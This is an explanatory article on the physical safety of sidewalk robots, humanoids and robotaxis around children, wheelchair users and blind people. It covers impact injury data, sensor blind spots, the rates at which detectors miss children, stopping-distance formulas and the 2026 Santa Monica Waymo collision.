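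The study's advice to keep meeting speeds below 1.5 meters per second works for direct blows to a child's head and chest, but it does not make knocking someone down safe. A limit on contact force alone would miss most of the risk in the slow tests.

### Soft covers

A soft cover spreads the blow over a longer time and a larger area. The EPFL researchers simulated one but did not crash-test it. In their model, replacing the nylon plate with EPDM rubber cut the peak acceleration of the child's head by up to 82% and the HIC by up to 93%. A softer plastic, HDPE, reduced injury by 29%, and stiff carbon fiber increased it by 15%.

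These figures rest on a model that the researchers fitted to three blows with one hard material. The rubber is about 500 times less stiff than nylon, so this is a long extrapolation. Thickness also matters, because a thin cover can compress completely, and the head then hits whatever is behind it. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped a 5-kilogram weight from one meter onto a material that stiffens under sudden impact. A 6-millimeter layer cut the peak force by 70% and a 12-millimeter layer by 87%.

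Soft covers are the obvious way to protect a child who runs into a stationary robot, since they work at any robot speed and need no sensors. They protect less against falls, because a cushioned push can still knock someone over.

### One small dummy

The child dummy represents only one body size. A crawling baby, a 16-month-old like the boy at Stanford and a ten-year-old all differ in weight, and the robot would hit each at a different height. The researchers had no dummy of an old person, a small woman or a pregnant woman, whose belly may be level with the front of a robot. They hit the child dummy's head only with the 133-kilogram robot, although the reduced-mass calculation suggests that the lighter robot would have done nearly as much harm.

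There is also little data on what injures children, so engineers mostly scale adult limits for body size and tissue strength. The chest estimates predict broken ribs, but a blow can damage the organs underneath without breaking any. The dummy's chest is stiffer than a child's. The tests also did not assess brain injury from head rotation. The finding of "no significant risk" at low speed therefore applies only to injuries that this dummy can register.

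Impact studies on the bodies of older donors give much wider confidence intervals than studies on those of younger donors, according to a paper cited in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023).

In a more recent test, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*) drove a waist-high litter-collecting robot for parks into instruments that compress like human tissue, rather than into a dummy. Its target speed is 0.3 meters per second when it drives itself. When a person steered it remotely, it went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force, so a speed limit that applies only to autonomous driving would not have covered those impacts.

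### Contact limits from the factory

The instruments in the park test come from factories, where engineers use them to check robots against force and pressure limits for each part of the body. ISO published the limits in its 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and kept them unchanged in the 2025 edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains the rule that an unintended contact must not exceed the onset of pain.

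Many of the numbers come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, since tissue tolerates a brief load better. From the permitted force F, the stiffness of the tissue k and the masses of the robot and the body part, Zanella and colleagues derive the highest permitted speed:

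v = (F / √k) × √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Pain limits are stricter than injury limits. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) quotes a pain limit of 140 newtons for sustained contact, and doubling it gives 280 newtons for brief contact. The gentlest chest blow in the EPFL tests reached 361 newtons and carried a 0.4% chance of serious injury. The limits differ by body part, so this comparison is rough, but a healthy adult who feels a little pain is usually far from serious injury.

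Even for adults, the limits are uncertain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that three quarters of the subjects felt pain at levels below the official limits. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested 37 people with impacts and found that results vary considerably between studies because each uses different contact conditions.

The Mainz tests included no children, and it would be hard to justify pressing on a three-year-old until it hurts. A frail person may have an adult's sense of pain but much weaker bones, so the force that causes pain could be close to the force that causes a fracture. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial standards assume the people near the machine are healthy.

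The speed formula has a further flaw when applied to children. For a blow to the leg, the specification sets the human mass at 75 kilograms, the whole body of a standing adult. Using 15 kilograms for a child, with everything else unchanged, raises the permitted speed of a 60-kilogram robot by two thirds, because a lighter body gives way more easily and this lowers the contact force. But a lighter body is also easier to knock over, and the formula doesn't account for the impact with the ground.

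*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that any claim of contact safety should name the intended users, task, environment and kinds of contact allowed. By that rule, a robot that meets ISO/TS 15066 can be called safe for contact with healthy adults, but its maker would need separate evidence to make that claim for toddlers.

### Swinging limbs and falling humanoids

An arm or leg can move much faster than the robot it belongs to. It also has less effective mass (the mass that acts on the other body in the collision), but even an effective mass of only 3 kilograms gives a reduced mass of 1.4 kilograms against a child's head, more than half the maximum. For a kick like the one in Xinjiang, the speed of the foot would therefore matter more than the robot's total mass of 32 kilograms.

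The shape of the part that strikes also affects injury, and a hard edge on a robot's hand can undo much of the benefit of moving slowly. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) tested three shapes by striking substitutes for human hands with masses of 3 to 9 kilograms. With the worst shape, the more common type of injury occurred in 63% of cases at speeds up to 2 meters per second and in 17% of cases below 0.5 meters per second. With another shape, it never occurred below 0.5 meters per second.

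Humanoid makers have published few measurements of how hard their machines hit. In tests by Wang and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer EngineAI, the arm of a 42-kilogram humanoid struck a punching bag with a peak pressure of 19.4 megapascals. A soft cover reduced this to 8.0 megapascals. The film on the bag recorded pressure at each point rather than total force, so the tests show that covers help but not whether the blow would injure a child.

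*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued it for wrongful termination on November 21, 2025. According to Futurism, Gruendel says that impact tests of the Figure 02 humanoid measured twenty times the pain threshold, and he estimates that the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. The company denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. Without the test data, outsiders can't tell which body part, speed and contact surface these figures refer to.

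A humanoid can also injure someone by falling. The top of a rigid 1.4-meter pole that tips over hits the ground at more than 6 meters per second, twice the highest speed in the EPFL tests. A real robot bends at the joints and usually lands more slowly. But a child underneath it would be caught between the robot and the ground, so this is the clamped case, in which the robot's full weight counts.

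The published measurements are of robots hitting the floor. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a Unitree G1 that went limp landed with force peaks above 400 newtons. When Wang and colleagues pushed their humanoid over, the peak pressure under its torso was 123 megapascals, or 72 megapascals with soft covers. The floor is much harder than a person, so these figures don't measure the load a falling robot would put on a child.

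Researchers are also training humanoid robots to fall with less damage to themselves. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the controller in *SafeFall* (2025) reduced the peak contact force by 68% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. It turns the body and stretches out an arm to shield the head and hands, which are expensive to repair. But an arm that shoots out to break the robot's fall could hit a child who would otherwise have been out of reach.

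## Detecting small, low and hidden people

A robot has to detect a child before it can slow down for one. Its sensors measure light or sound coming back from the surroundings. Detection software picks out objects in these measurements, tracking software links the detections over time, and classification software identifies what each object is. Errors early in this chain carry through to the end, because no later step can identify a baby that the sensors missed.

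### What a flat laser scan hits

Many mobile robots get their basic protection from a laser scanner that sweeps a beam in a single horizontal plane. If anything enters a preset area near the robot, called the protective field, the scanner triggers a protective stop. The scanner detects only what crosses the plane, so the plane's height is important. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) warns that the device may not detect people lying on the floor if the plane is higher than 200 millimeters. For an outdoor model, SICK's *Operating instructions outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022) sets the same limit and calls 150 millimeters suitable in many cases.

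Engineers check a scanner with a tube 200 millimeters in diameter that represents a person lying down, according to *Exceptional features in the design of conveyors using laser scanners*. A scan plane 150 millimeters above the ground cuts through the tube along a strip 173 millimeters wide. The same plane would pass 30 millimeters above the chest of a toddler lying down if the chest were 120 millimeters deep, although it may still hit the head. The plane is also not perfectly flat. The S3000 scanner's plane may be up to 70 millimeters too high or too low at a distance of 5.5 meters, and if an uneven sidewalk tilts the scanner upward by one degree, the plane rises another 35 millimeters every two meters.

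The table shows roughly what a scan at 150 millimeters would hit and miss, assuming typical sizes of bodies and equipment.

| Person or object | What the scan hits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching toddler | Shins | The head, leaning forward over the feet |
| Crawling baby | Arms and thighs | The head, or the whole trunk if the baby lies flat |
| Adult lying on the ground | Chest and hips | An outstretched arm |
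| Wheelchair user | Shins and front wheels | A low footrest, or a raised leg rest above the plane |
| Blind person with a white cane | Legs | The cane, about a meter ahead |
| Guide dog | Four thin legs | The body, above the plane |

The scanner may miss the cane and the dog's legs because of its resolution, the size of the smallest object it reliably detects. SICK considers 70 millimeters sufficient on a vehicle because the scanner is moving. On a stationary machine, the same setting can miss a human ankle when the beams pass on either side of it. Even the finest setting, 30 millimeters, is more than twice the thickness of a typical white cane.

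Factory rules about the height of the plane also assume fairly large people. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such sensors, covers people aged 14 and over, according to *3D detection zone* (2026) by DGUV, the umbrella organization of Germany's accident insurers. DGUV had 43 pupils of at least that age try to crawl under an invisible detection zone. With the lower edge at 300 millimeters, 41 succeeded. At 250 millimeters, 30 of 41 did, and at 200 millimeters only one. A toddler is much smaller than these pupils, but engineers can't extend the zone to the floor, because the sensor would then detect the floor as an obstacle.

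The S3000 manual also assumes that "the person recognizes the danger and stands still", so it leaves out the person's walking speed when calculating how far the protective field must extend in front of a vehicle. A crawling baby may not recognize the danger or stop moving.

### Cameras, depth sensors and sound

Raising the scanner only changes what it misses. In simulations for *Parse Geometry from a Line* (2016), a scan at 20 centimeters missed chair seats, while one at 80 centimeters missed both chair seats and garbage bins. A camera covers many heights at once but usually has a blind zone close to the robot.

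Suppose a camera sits 60 centimeters above the ground at the front of a robot, and its view extends 30 degrees below the horizontal. A crawling baby 30 centimeters tall is completely out of view when closer than (60 − 30) / tan 30°, or about 52 centimeters. Even if the robot stops correctly when the baby is a meter away, it may start again once the baby crawls up to the bumper, because the camera then shows a clear path. Tracking software can prevent this by storing the baby's last position until another sensor confirms that the space is empty.

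Designers can also point a sensor at the blind zone. *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020) explains that a cleaning machine's chassis often blocks its top-mounted 3D laser scanner's view of the floor just ahead. Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in the image, can cover this area. The software fits a flat surface to the floor and treats anything that sticks up far enough as an obstacle. For factory robots, *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes a system that projects a line of laser light close to the robot and detects breaks in the line, which a hand or foot could cause. Where safety rules don't permit the laser, an LED can replace it, but its light is harder to detect on a floor of similar color.

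Ultrasonic sensors send out sound and time the echoes. Sonair's ADAR One, for example, covers 180 degrees horizontally and vertically up to five meters away, according to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*. It can therefore detect a raised leg rest or a dog's body, which a flat scan would miss. Soft clothing and slanted surfaces generally return weaker echoes than a wall, so a maker still needs to test the sensor with a child in a thick winter coat.

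None of these sensors can reliably detect a child behind a parked van. Kobayashi and Motoi (2024), in *BSL*, had a robot estimate which areas behind corners and obstacles it couldn't see, and plan its route to account for the possibility that someone might emerge from them. This method doesn't need to detect anyone, but it works only if the robot recognizes that an area is hidden and does not treat it as empty.

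### How often detectors miss children

The best-known figures on missed children come from road vehicles. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images taken from cars, with 19,524 adults and 591 children labeled by hand. On average, the detectors missed 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. The two detectors that missed the fewest people overall still missed about 26% of children and 5% of adults. At night, the average miss rates rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults, although the one dataset taken entirely at night included only 68 children.

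The test left out the hardest cases, because it included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. But it counted a detection only if the software's box matched the person's outline closely enough, so some "missed" children may have been detected with a poorly fitting box. A robot would probably have stopped for some of them.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found higher miss rates for children in all 24 best-performing methods it examined. It suggested this was because children are rare in the training images, look small, and run, play and bend down more than adults do.

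A child's small size should matter less for detection on a sidewalk than on a road. At 50 meters, the distance that matters for a fast car, a child one meter tall is about 16 pixels high on one of the two thermal cameras in *LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset (LYNRED-MDS)* (2026) and 23 on the other. At 5 meters, the same child would be ten times as tall in the image. A robot also gets many images of each person. A detector that misses 26% of children in single images would miss only about 0.1% of them five times in a row if misses were independent. The real figure is likely to be much higher, because a child who is half hidden in one image is usually still half hidden in the next.

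*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, and found that hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. Cascade R-CNN, an older design, missed the fewest people and showed the smallest differences between poses, so a newer detector is not necessarily safer. It was also one of the two best detectors in the 2023 study, where it missed 27% of children. The 2025 study did not compare ages. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) points out that traditional datasets don't label age, which makes it hard to tell whether the gap between children and adults has narrowed.

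Recognizing that a person is a child is harder than detecting a person, probably because a small child near the camera looks much like a tall adult farther away. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reports average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Its method scored 45.4 for strollers and 32.1 for children. Three earlier methods scored 3.9 to 6.0 for children. The scores also fall when a child is labeled an adult, so 32.1 doesn't mean that the system missed two thirds of the children. For avoiding a collision, mistaking a child for an adult is much better than missing the child, as *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) argues.

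A vehicle that is supposed to take extra care around children has to recognize them. Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023) summarizes the Intercept's reporting on internal documents from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. One safety assessment warned that Cruise's cars "may not exercise additional care around children". Cruise disputed that its cars failed to detect children or to drive with appropriate caution near them. According to one memo, the company ran fewer driverless cars during the day so that they would meet fewer children, which reduced the risk but did not fix the technical problem.

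### People on the ground, in wheelchairs or with canes

A detector can score well overall and still fail almost completely on one group. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026), a study of search-and-rescue robots, trained detectors with and without examples of people lying down. Without those examples, most detectors' overall scores fell only modestly, but scores for people lying down fell almost to zero across detector designs. A sidewalk robot trained mostly on upright pedestrians may therefore fail to recognize someone it has knocked over.

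Camera height can cause similar trouble. *Omobot* (2024) describes a robot whose camera is only 15 centimeters above the ground, which made it worse at estimating people's poses. The robot therefore transforms each image to approximate the view from human height. High cameras can also cause problems. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a common detector looking down from above found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another. Missed people were a bigger problem there than errors in position. A detector's published accuracy may therefore not hold on a robot whose camera is at ankle height.

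*PMMA* (2026), a Polytechnique Montréal dataset of people using mobility aids, gives more recent results on disability. The seven detectors tested did worst on cane users, whom they often confused with pedestrians without any aid, probably because a cane is so thin. They did better on wheelchair users but often confused them with people using walkers. In most of these mix-ups the robot would still detect a person, but it might not keep out of the space where a cane is swinging.

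*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 17,000 images from hospitals and other indoor places. The dataset has separate categories for wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but none for white canes or guide dogs.

### Guaranteed detection and learned recognition

Manufacturers of safety-rated sensors state a rate of dangerous failures, meaning faults that could prevent the sensor from stopping the robot when it should. For the S3000 scanner, SICK gives an average of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one every 12.5 million hours. A fleet of 3,000 robots, each running ten hours a day with one such scanner, would have about one dangerous failure a year. A failure would injure someone only if they were in the robot's way at that moment.

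This rate does not include cases where a toddler is lying below the scan plane. A scanner that misses the toddler is working as specified, because the guarantee covers only objects that are large enough, reflect enough light and cross the plane. The scanner stops the robot for any such object, whether it is a child, a post or a cardboard box.

The S3000 is rated at performance level d, the second highest of five. Until recently, few 3D sensors had safety ratings. SICK's safeVisionary2, a depth camera, has the next lower rating, level c (Robotics and Automation News, 2023). The ADAR One reached level d in 2026, according to Wiley Industry News' *Adar One 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Expands Safety Concepts in Robotics* (2026). Its stated rate of dangerous failures is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, at most about twice the S3000's. This removes much of the old trade-off between a high safety rating and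 the ability to detect people at more than one height.

A learned classifier can tell a child from a post because it was trained on many examples of both. Its makers can measure how often it misses people in a test set, but the result holds only for people and scenes similar to those in the test. In the rescue study, for example, detection collapsed for people who were lying down. This can happen even when the classifier's hardware and software are working correctly.

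Engineers can use both a classifier to help the robot choose its route and speed, and a safety-rated sensor to stop it if something gets too close. *Certified Control* (2021) applies a similar idea to cars, with a simple monitor that checks laser measurements for obstacles. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and it can rule out only obstacles that exceed both a minimum width and a minimum height. It has particular difficulty with thin horizontal objects, so it might miss the edge of a wheelchair footrest.

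### Whether a robot should recognize vulnerable people

Paez-Granados and Billard, who ran the EPFL crash tests, propose that robots label people by age or gender, within privacy rules, and adapt their driving to each person's risk of injury. The alternative is to treat everyone as if they were the most easily injured person who might be there.

Slowing a robot from 6 kilometers per hour to 1 meter per second (3.6 kilometers per hour) increases the time it takes to travel a kilometer from 10 minutes to almost 17. An operator making the same deliveries would then have about two thirds more robots on the sidewalk at any moment. The extra robots would also burden bystanders. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities for *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, and the participants felt that they had to compete with robots for space.

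But a robot that saves time through recognition depends on its classifier being right. If it slows down only for people it recognizes as children, and it fails to recognize one child in five, it will approach that child at full speed. Starting slowly and speeding up only around recognized adults is safer, because the robot stays slow when the classifier is uncertain, but it will still approach a child at full speed if it mistakes the child for an adult. Given the measured error rates, there is a stronger case for using a speed that is safe for an unrecognized child wherever one could be close.

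Recognizing who is nearby is much less risky when the robot uses it only to add care on top of such a speed. A robot could wait longer before restarting near a toddler, or move off a curb ramp when a wheelchair user approaches. A stationary robot blocked Emily Ackerman's way off the street, so a rule of stopping for everyone would not have helped her. Robotics practitioners interviewed by Han and colleagues said that companies often deal with accessibility only after problems arise, so robots are unlikely to behave this way unless someone asks for it early.

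Measured height may be a better trigger for slowing down than estimated age. A depth sensor can detect that something ahead is less than 1.3 meters tall without classifying it as a child, a wheelchair user or an adult tying a shoe. All three are good reasons to slow down, and slowing for a trash can delays the robot by only a few seconds. A height rule would miss an old man of average height with brittle bones, though a camera couldn't detect his condition either.

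Height also reveals less about a person than a label for age, gender or disability, which are sensitive details the person never agreed to provide. Depth images can hide faces, although they can still show that someone uses a wheelchair. Labels may also lead to unfair treatment. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) warns that AI models used for driving can pick up human drivers' known racial and gender biases about whom to let cross.

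An operator can avoid labels by setting speeds according to place and time, much as Cruise reduced its daytime driving. A delivery robot could slow down outside a school when classes end. This rule would not protect a child out alone at nine in the evening, when cameras also miss the most children.

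## Speed and stopping distance for people who may run

After a robot detects a child, it needs time and distance to stop, and the child may keep running toward it in the meantime. The separation distance has to cover both movements. If the robot starts to react while the child is at least that far away, it stops before the child can reach it.

### The separation distance, term by term

Suppose a robot is moving at speed vr toward a person who is moving toward it at speed vh. For a short reaction time T, the robot carries on at full speed while the sensor takes its measurement, the software processes it and the brakes engage. In that time it covers vr·T. It then slows down at a steady rate a and needs vr/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is half of vr, so it covers another vr²/(2a). The person keeps moving for the whole period and covers vh(T + vr/a). The sum is:

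S = vh(T + vr/a) + vr·T + vr²/(2a) + C

C allows for errors in the measured positions and for how far an arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) gives the factory version from ISO/TS 15066, which has the same structure and lets engineers use either the person's measured speed or a constant 1.6 meters per second.

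The table gives S for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 meters per second squared, and omits C. The last row uses the top speed of the newer Serve robot, which may brake harder or more gently than this.

| Robot speed | Adult walking at 1.6 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.1 m | 1.9 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.7 m | 4.2 m |
| 4.9 m/s | 11.9 m | 15.7 m |

At 1.5 meters per second, the robot takes 1.05 seconds to stop and travels only about a meter. The child runs the other 3.15 meters of the gap in that time. The robot's speed, brakes and reaction time determine how long the child can keep running before the robot stops.

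Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 45 centimeters to the distance needed in this example. If wet leaves halve the braking force, the robot needs 7.0 meters instead of 4.2. A restaurant robot that brakes much harder may spill soup or tip over.

T also has to be the longest reaction time. If a camera system normally responds in a tenth of a second but occasionally takes half a second, T is half a second. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* makes this point about worst-case software execution times. Engineers measuring the response of a complete machine take the highest of ten measurements, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*.

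### How fast children run

ISO 13855 uses 1.6 meters per second for walking and 2.0 for a moving hand or arm. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery — Positioning of safeguards* (2024), leaves out children under 14 and does not consider running, jumping or falling. Under the older wording, which SAI Global (2017) published as an Australian standard, designers were to allow for the possibility that children "might be quicker" and that a sensor might detect them later, but it included no speed for children.

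Ljubičić, Gregorc and Petrić (2025), in *Sex- and Age-Specific Characteristics of Running Performance*, measured 405 kindergarten children in Croatia and Slovenia. The children sprinted ten meters from a standing start, and infrared sensors recorded them about halfway along. Three-year-old boys averaged 2.9 meters per second and girls 2.8. Six-year-old boys averaged 3.9 and girls 3.8.

A speed of 3 meters per second is close to an average three-year-old's sprint and well below a worst case. With 3.9 meters per second in the formula, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second needs 5.1 meters instead of 4.2, and older children run even faster.

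Children don't always sprint. Preschoolers running at a pace they chose averaged 7.4 kilometers per hour, or about 2.1 meters per second, in *Plasticity of muscle synergies through fractionation and merging*. A child standing two meters from the robot also needs a few steps to get up to speed, so the formula overstates how quickly that child would arrive, but it doesn't do so for a child who is already running when the robot first detects them.

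The robot may also be speeding up when it detects the child. This is common on a sidewalk, where a robot may have to restart many times in one trip. If it is gaining 1 meter per second every second, it reaches 1.8 meters per second before the brakes engage, and the required gap grows from 4.2 to 4.9 meters. Pilz notes that the 2024 edition has a formula for moving machines that includes their acceleration.

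### The worst-case region

The separation distance assumes that the person and the robot are heading straight at each other. For other directions, planning software can calculate a *worst-case region*, which is every place the person could reach within a given time at an assumed top speed. On open ground, this region is a circle around the person that grows as the time gets longer, but walls and fences block parts of it.

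In the 1.05 seconds that the robot in the example needs to stop, a child running at 3 meters per second could reach any point in a circle of 31 square meters, compared with about 9 square meters for the walking adult. The software also calculates the area the robot will cover while it stops. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* calls this area the "robot safety space" and treats it separately from the person's space. If the two areas never overlap while the robot is moving, the robot can't hit the person.

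The stopping-distance calculation doesn't require predicting where a child will go, so it would have covered the boy at Stanford Shopping Center, who by the company's account changed direction and ran backward into the robot. But it depends on the assumed top speed of the people nearby. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* describes a robot arm that can always stop in time if nobody moves faster than 2 meters per second, which an average three-year-old can exceed.

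If a robot must allow for people running in any direction, it can hardly move near anyone. A child walking one meter to the side of a robot could turn and reach it in a third of a second at 3 meters per second. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react, so it can stop in time only if it is moving at about 0.07 meters per second or slower. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, it could pass the child at almost 0.5 meters per second. On a narrow sidewalk, a robot with the slower reaction would stand still much of the time, an example of what roboticists call the freezing problem.

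### What a robot at rest guarantees

A robot has *passive safety* if it is always at rest by the time anyone touches it. The separation distance and the worst-case region are both meant to achieve this. Passive safety is a limited guarantee, because a person can still run into the stationary robot, and it does not limit how hard the impact is.

A child who runs into a robot at 3 meters per second could take a severe blow, since that is close to the highest speed in the EPFL crash tests. If Knightscope's robot had already stopped when the boy ran into it, the robot met the condition for passive safety, but the boy still fell.

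A stronger guarantee, *passive friendly safety*, requires the robot to stop early enough for the other party to avoid it. The designer therefore adds the distance the person needs to react and stop. Suppose a child running at 3 meters per second takes one second to react and then slows at 3 meters per second squared. This adds 4.5 meters, so the robot in the example would have to react when the child is 8.7 meters away. For an adult walking at 1.6 meters per second, with the same reaction time and braking, the total would be 4.7 meters.

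| Guarantee | What the calculation proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Passive safety | The robot is at rest if contact occurs | The robot detects the person in time, its reaction and brakes are as good as stated, and the person is no faster than vh |
| Passive friendly safety | The robot also leaves the person enough room to stop | All of the above, and the person notices the robot, reacts in the assumed time and can stop |
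| No contact at all | The robot and the person never touch | The robot can control or outrun the person, which is unrealistic in public |

Stopping the robot early enough for a runner to avoid it works only if the runner notices the robot. This helps someone who looks up from a phone in time, but does little for a toddler looking backward or a blind man who can't tell that the robot has stopped in front of him. A soft front on the robot may protect them more than several extra meters of warning.

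### Blind corners, doorways and parked cars

The robot can't react to a child behind a wall, so the distance to the nearest hiding place limits its speed. Let D be the distance from the robot to the nearest place where an unseen person could be. To be at rest in time, the robot must keep S no greater than D. Solving the formula for vr, with C left out, gives the highest permitted speed:

vr = √[(aT + vh)² + 2a(D − vh·T)] − (aT + vh)

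The table uses the same brakes and reaction time as before and assumes the hidden person is already moving at full speed toward the robot.

| Distance to the hiding place | Limit for an adult at 1.6 m/s | Limit for a child at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.43 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.10 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.66 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| 4 m | 2.15 m/s | 1.44 m/s |

If a running child appears less than 0.9 meters from the robot, no speed is low enough for the robot to stop in time, because the child reaches it before it begins to brake. Distances this short are normal. A robot 60 centimeters wide that keeps to the middle of a two-meter sidewalk, with doorways on one side and parked cars on the other, passes both at 70 centimeters.

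The robot can often improve D by changing its path. If it swings away from a building before reaching the corner, it sees around the corner earlier and is farther from anyone who comes out. Kobayashi and Motoi's route planner, which accounts for hidden areas, can use this kind of maneuver. An operator can also choose a wider street or avoid the street with the kindergarten entrance when children are arriving or leaving.

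Where none of this works, the operator has to accept that a collision with a moving robot is possible, but slowing down still helps. If a child appears one meter ahead, running toward the robot at 3 meters per second, they collide before the brakes engage. The collision speed is 4.5 meters per second if the robot is moving at 1.5, and 3.5 if it is moving at 0.5. The slower collision has about 40% less energy but is still faster than any of the EPFL tests, so a speed limit alone isn't enough in such places.

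### The Santa Monica collision

A road accident shows how much depends on a vehicle's speed before a hidden child appears. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV and braked from about 17 miles per hour (27 km/h) to under 6 (10 km/h) before contact. Waymo also claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. At that speed the car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy.

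The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published preliminary findings in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign and crossed quickly between her car and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour, in a school zone with a limit of 25. It hit her near its right headlight, after she had crossed most of its width from the left. She fell, then walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries.

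The NTSB confirmed the initial speed but gave no speed at impact and no probable cause. It had not published a final report by early December. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a separate investigation. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB describes a line of cars waiting at the stop sign. NHTSA is asking whether the Waymo car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to speed limits and how it behaved after the impact.

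Waymo's comparison with a human driver doesn't show whether its car was cautious enough. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the company used its earlier model for the claim. That was probably NIEON, which simulates an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, explains that NIEON copies the automated car's behavior before the conflict and tests only the response after it begins. The simulated human would therefore also have approached the line of cars at 17 miles per hour. The model can show that Waymo's car reacted faster than an attentive person, but not that an attentive person would have been driving that fast.

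NIEON is a demanding benchmark for reactions because it models a driver who is always attentive and consistent, and Scanlon and colleagues point out that no real driver is. In their simulations of 16 conflicts from fatal crashes, the Waymo system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10.

The car's initial speed seems to have been decisive in Santa Monica. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 miles per hour would have stopped a car traveling at just under 16. The car had left an adjacent zone with a 15-mile-per-hour limit about 12 meters before the point of impact. If it had still been traveling at 15 when the girl came into view at the same distance, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her. This calculation assumes steady braking and uses Waymo's figure for the impact speed.

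In June, Waymo (2026) introduced the Reference Driver, a model that can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and slows down in advance. Applying it to the Santa Monica case could address the question that NIEON leaves out, but the result would depend on how much caution the model's designers consider normal for a competent driver outside a school.

### Writing "reasonably foreseeable" into a formula

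A car would never move if it had to be safe against everything other people might physically do. Engineers therefore set limits on what they expect of others. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, builds such limits into its driving rules. The simplest rule gives the gap d that a car must keep to the car in front:

d = v₁T + ½pT² + (v₁ + pT)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

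Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and T is the rear car's reaction time. The rule allows for the rear car accelerating at up to p during that time and then braking at b₁ or more. b₂ is the assumption about the other driver, the hardest the front car is expected to brake.

Suppose both cars travel at 10 meters per second, with T = 0.5 seconds, p = 2, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 8 meters per second squared. The required gap is 14.1 meters. If the front car hits a wall and stops dead, its deceleration exceeds b₂ and the last term disappears. The rear car then needs 20.4 meters, so it may crash even though it followed the rule.

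IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, deals with these assumptions more generally. It identifies which properties of other road users, such as speed, acceleration, braking or response time, a safety model has to limit in common situations. It doesn't set values for those limits, so two companies can both follow it while making very different assumptions about pedestrians. The standard is for automated road vehicles, but vh in the separation formula is the same kind of assumption, as is the belief that a hidden person might step out of a doorway but won't jump from a balcony.

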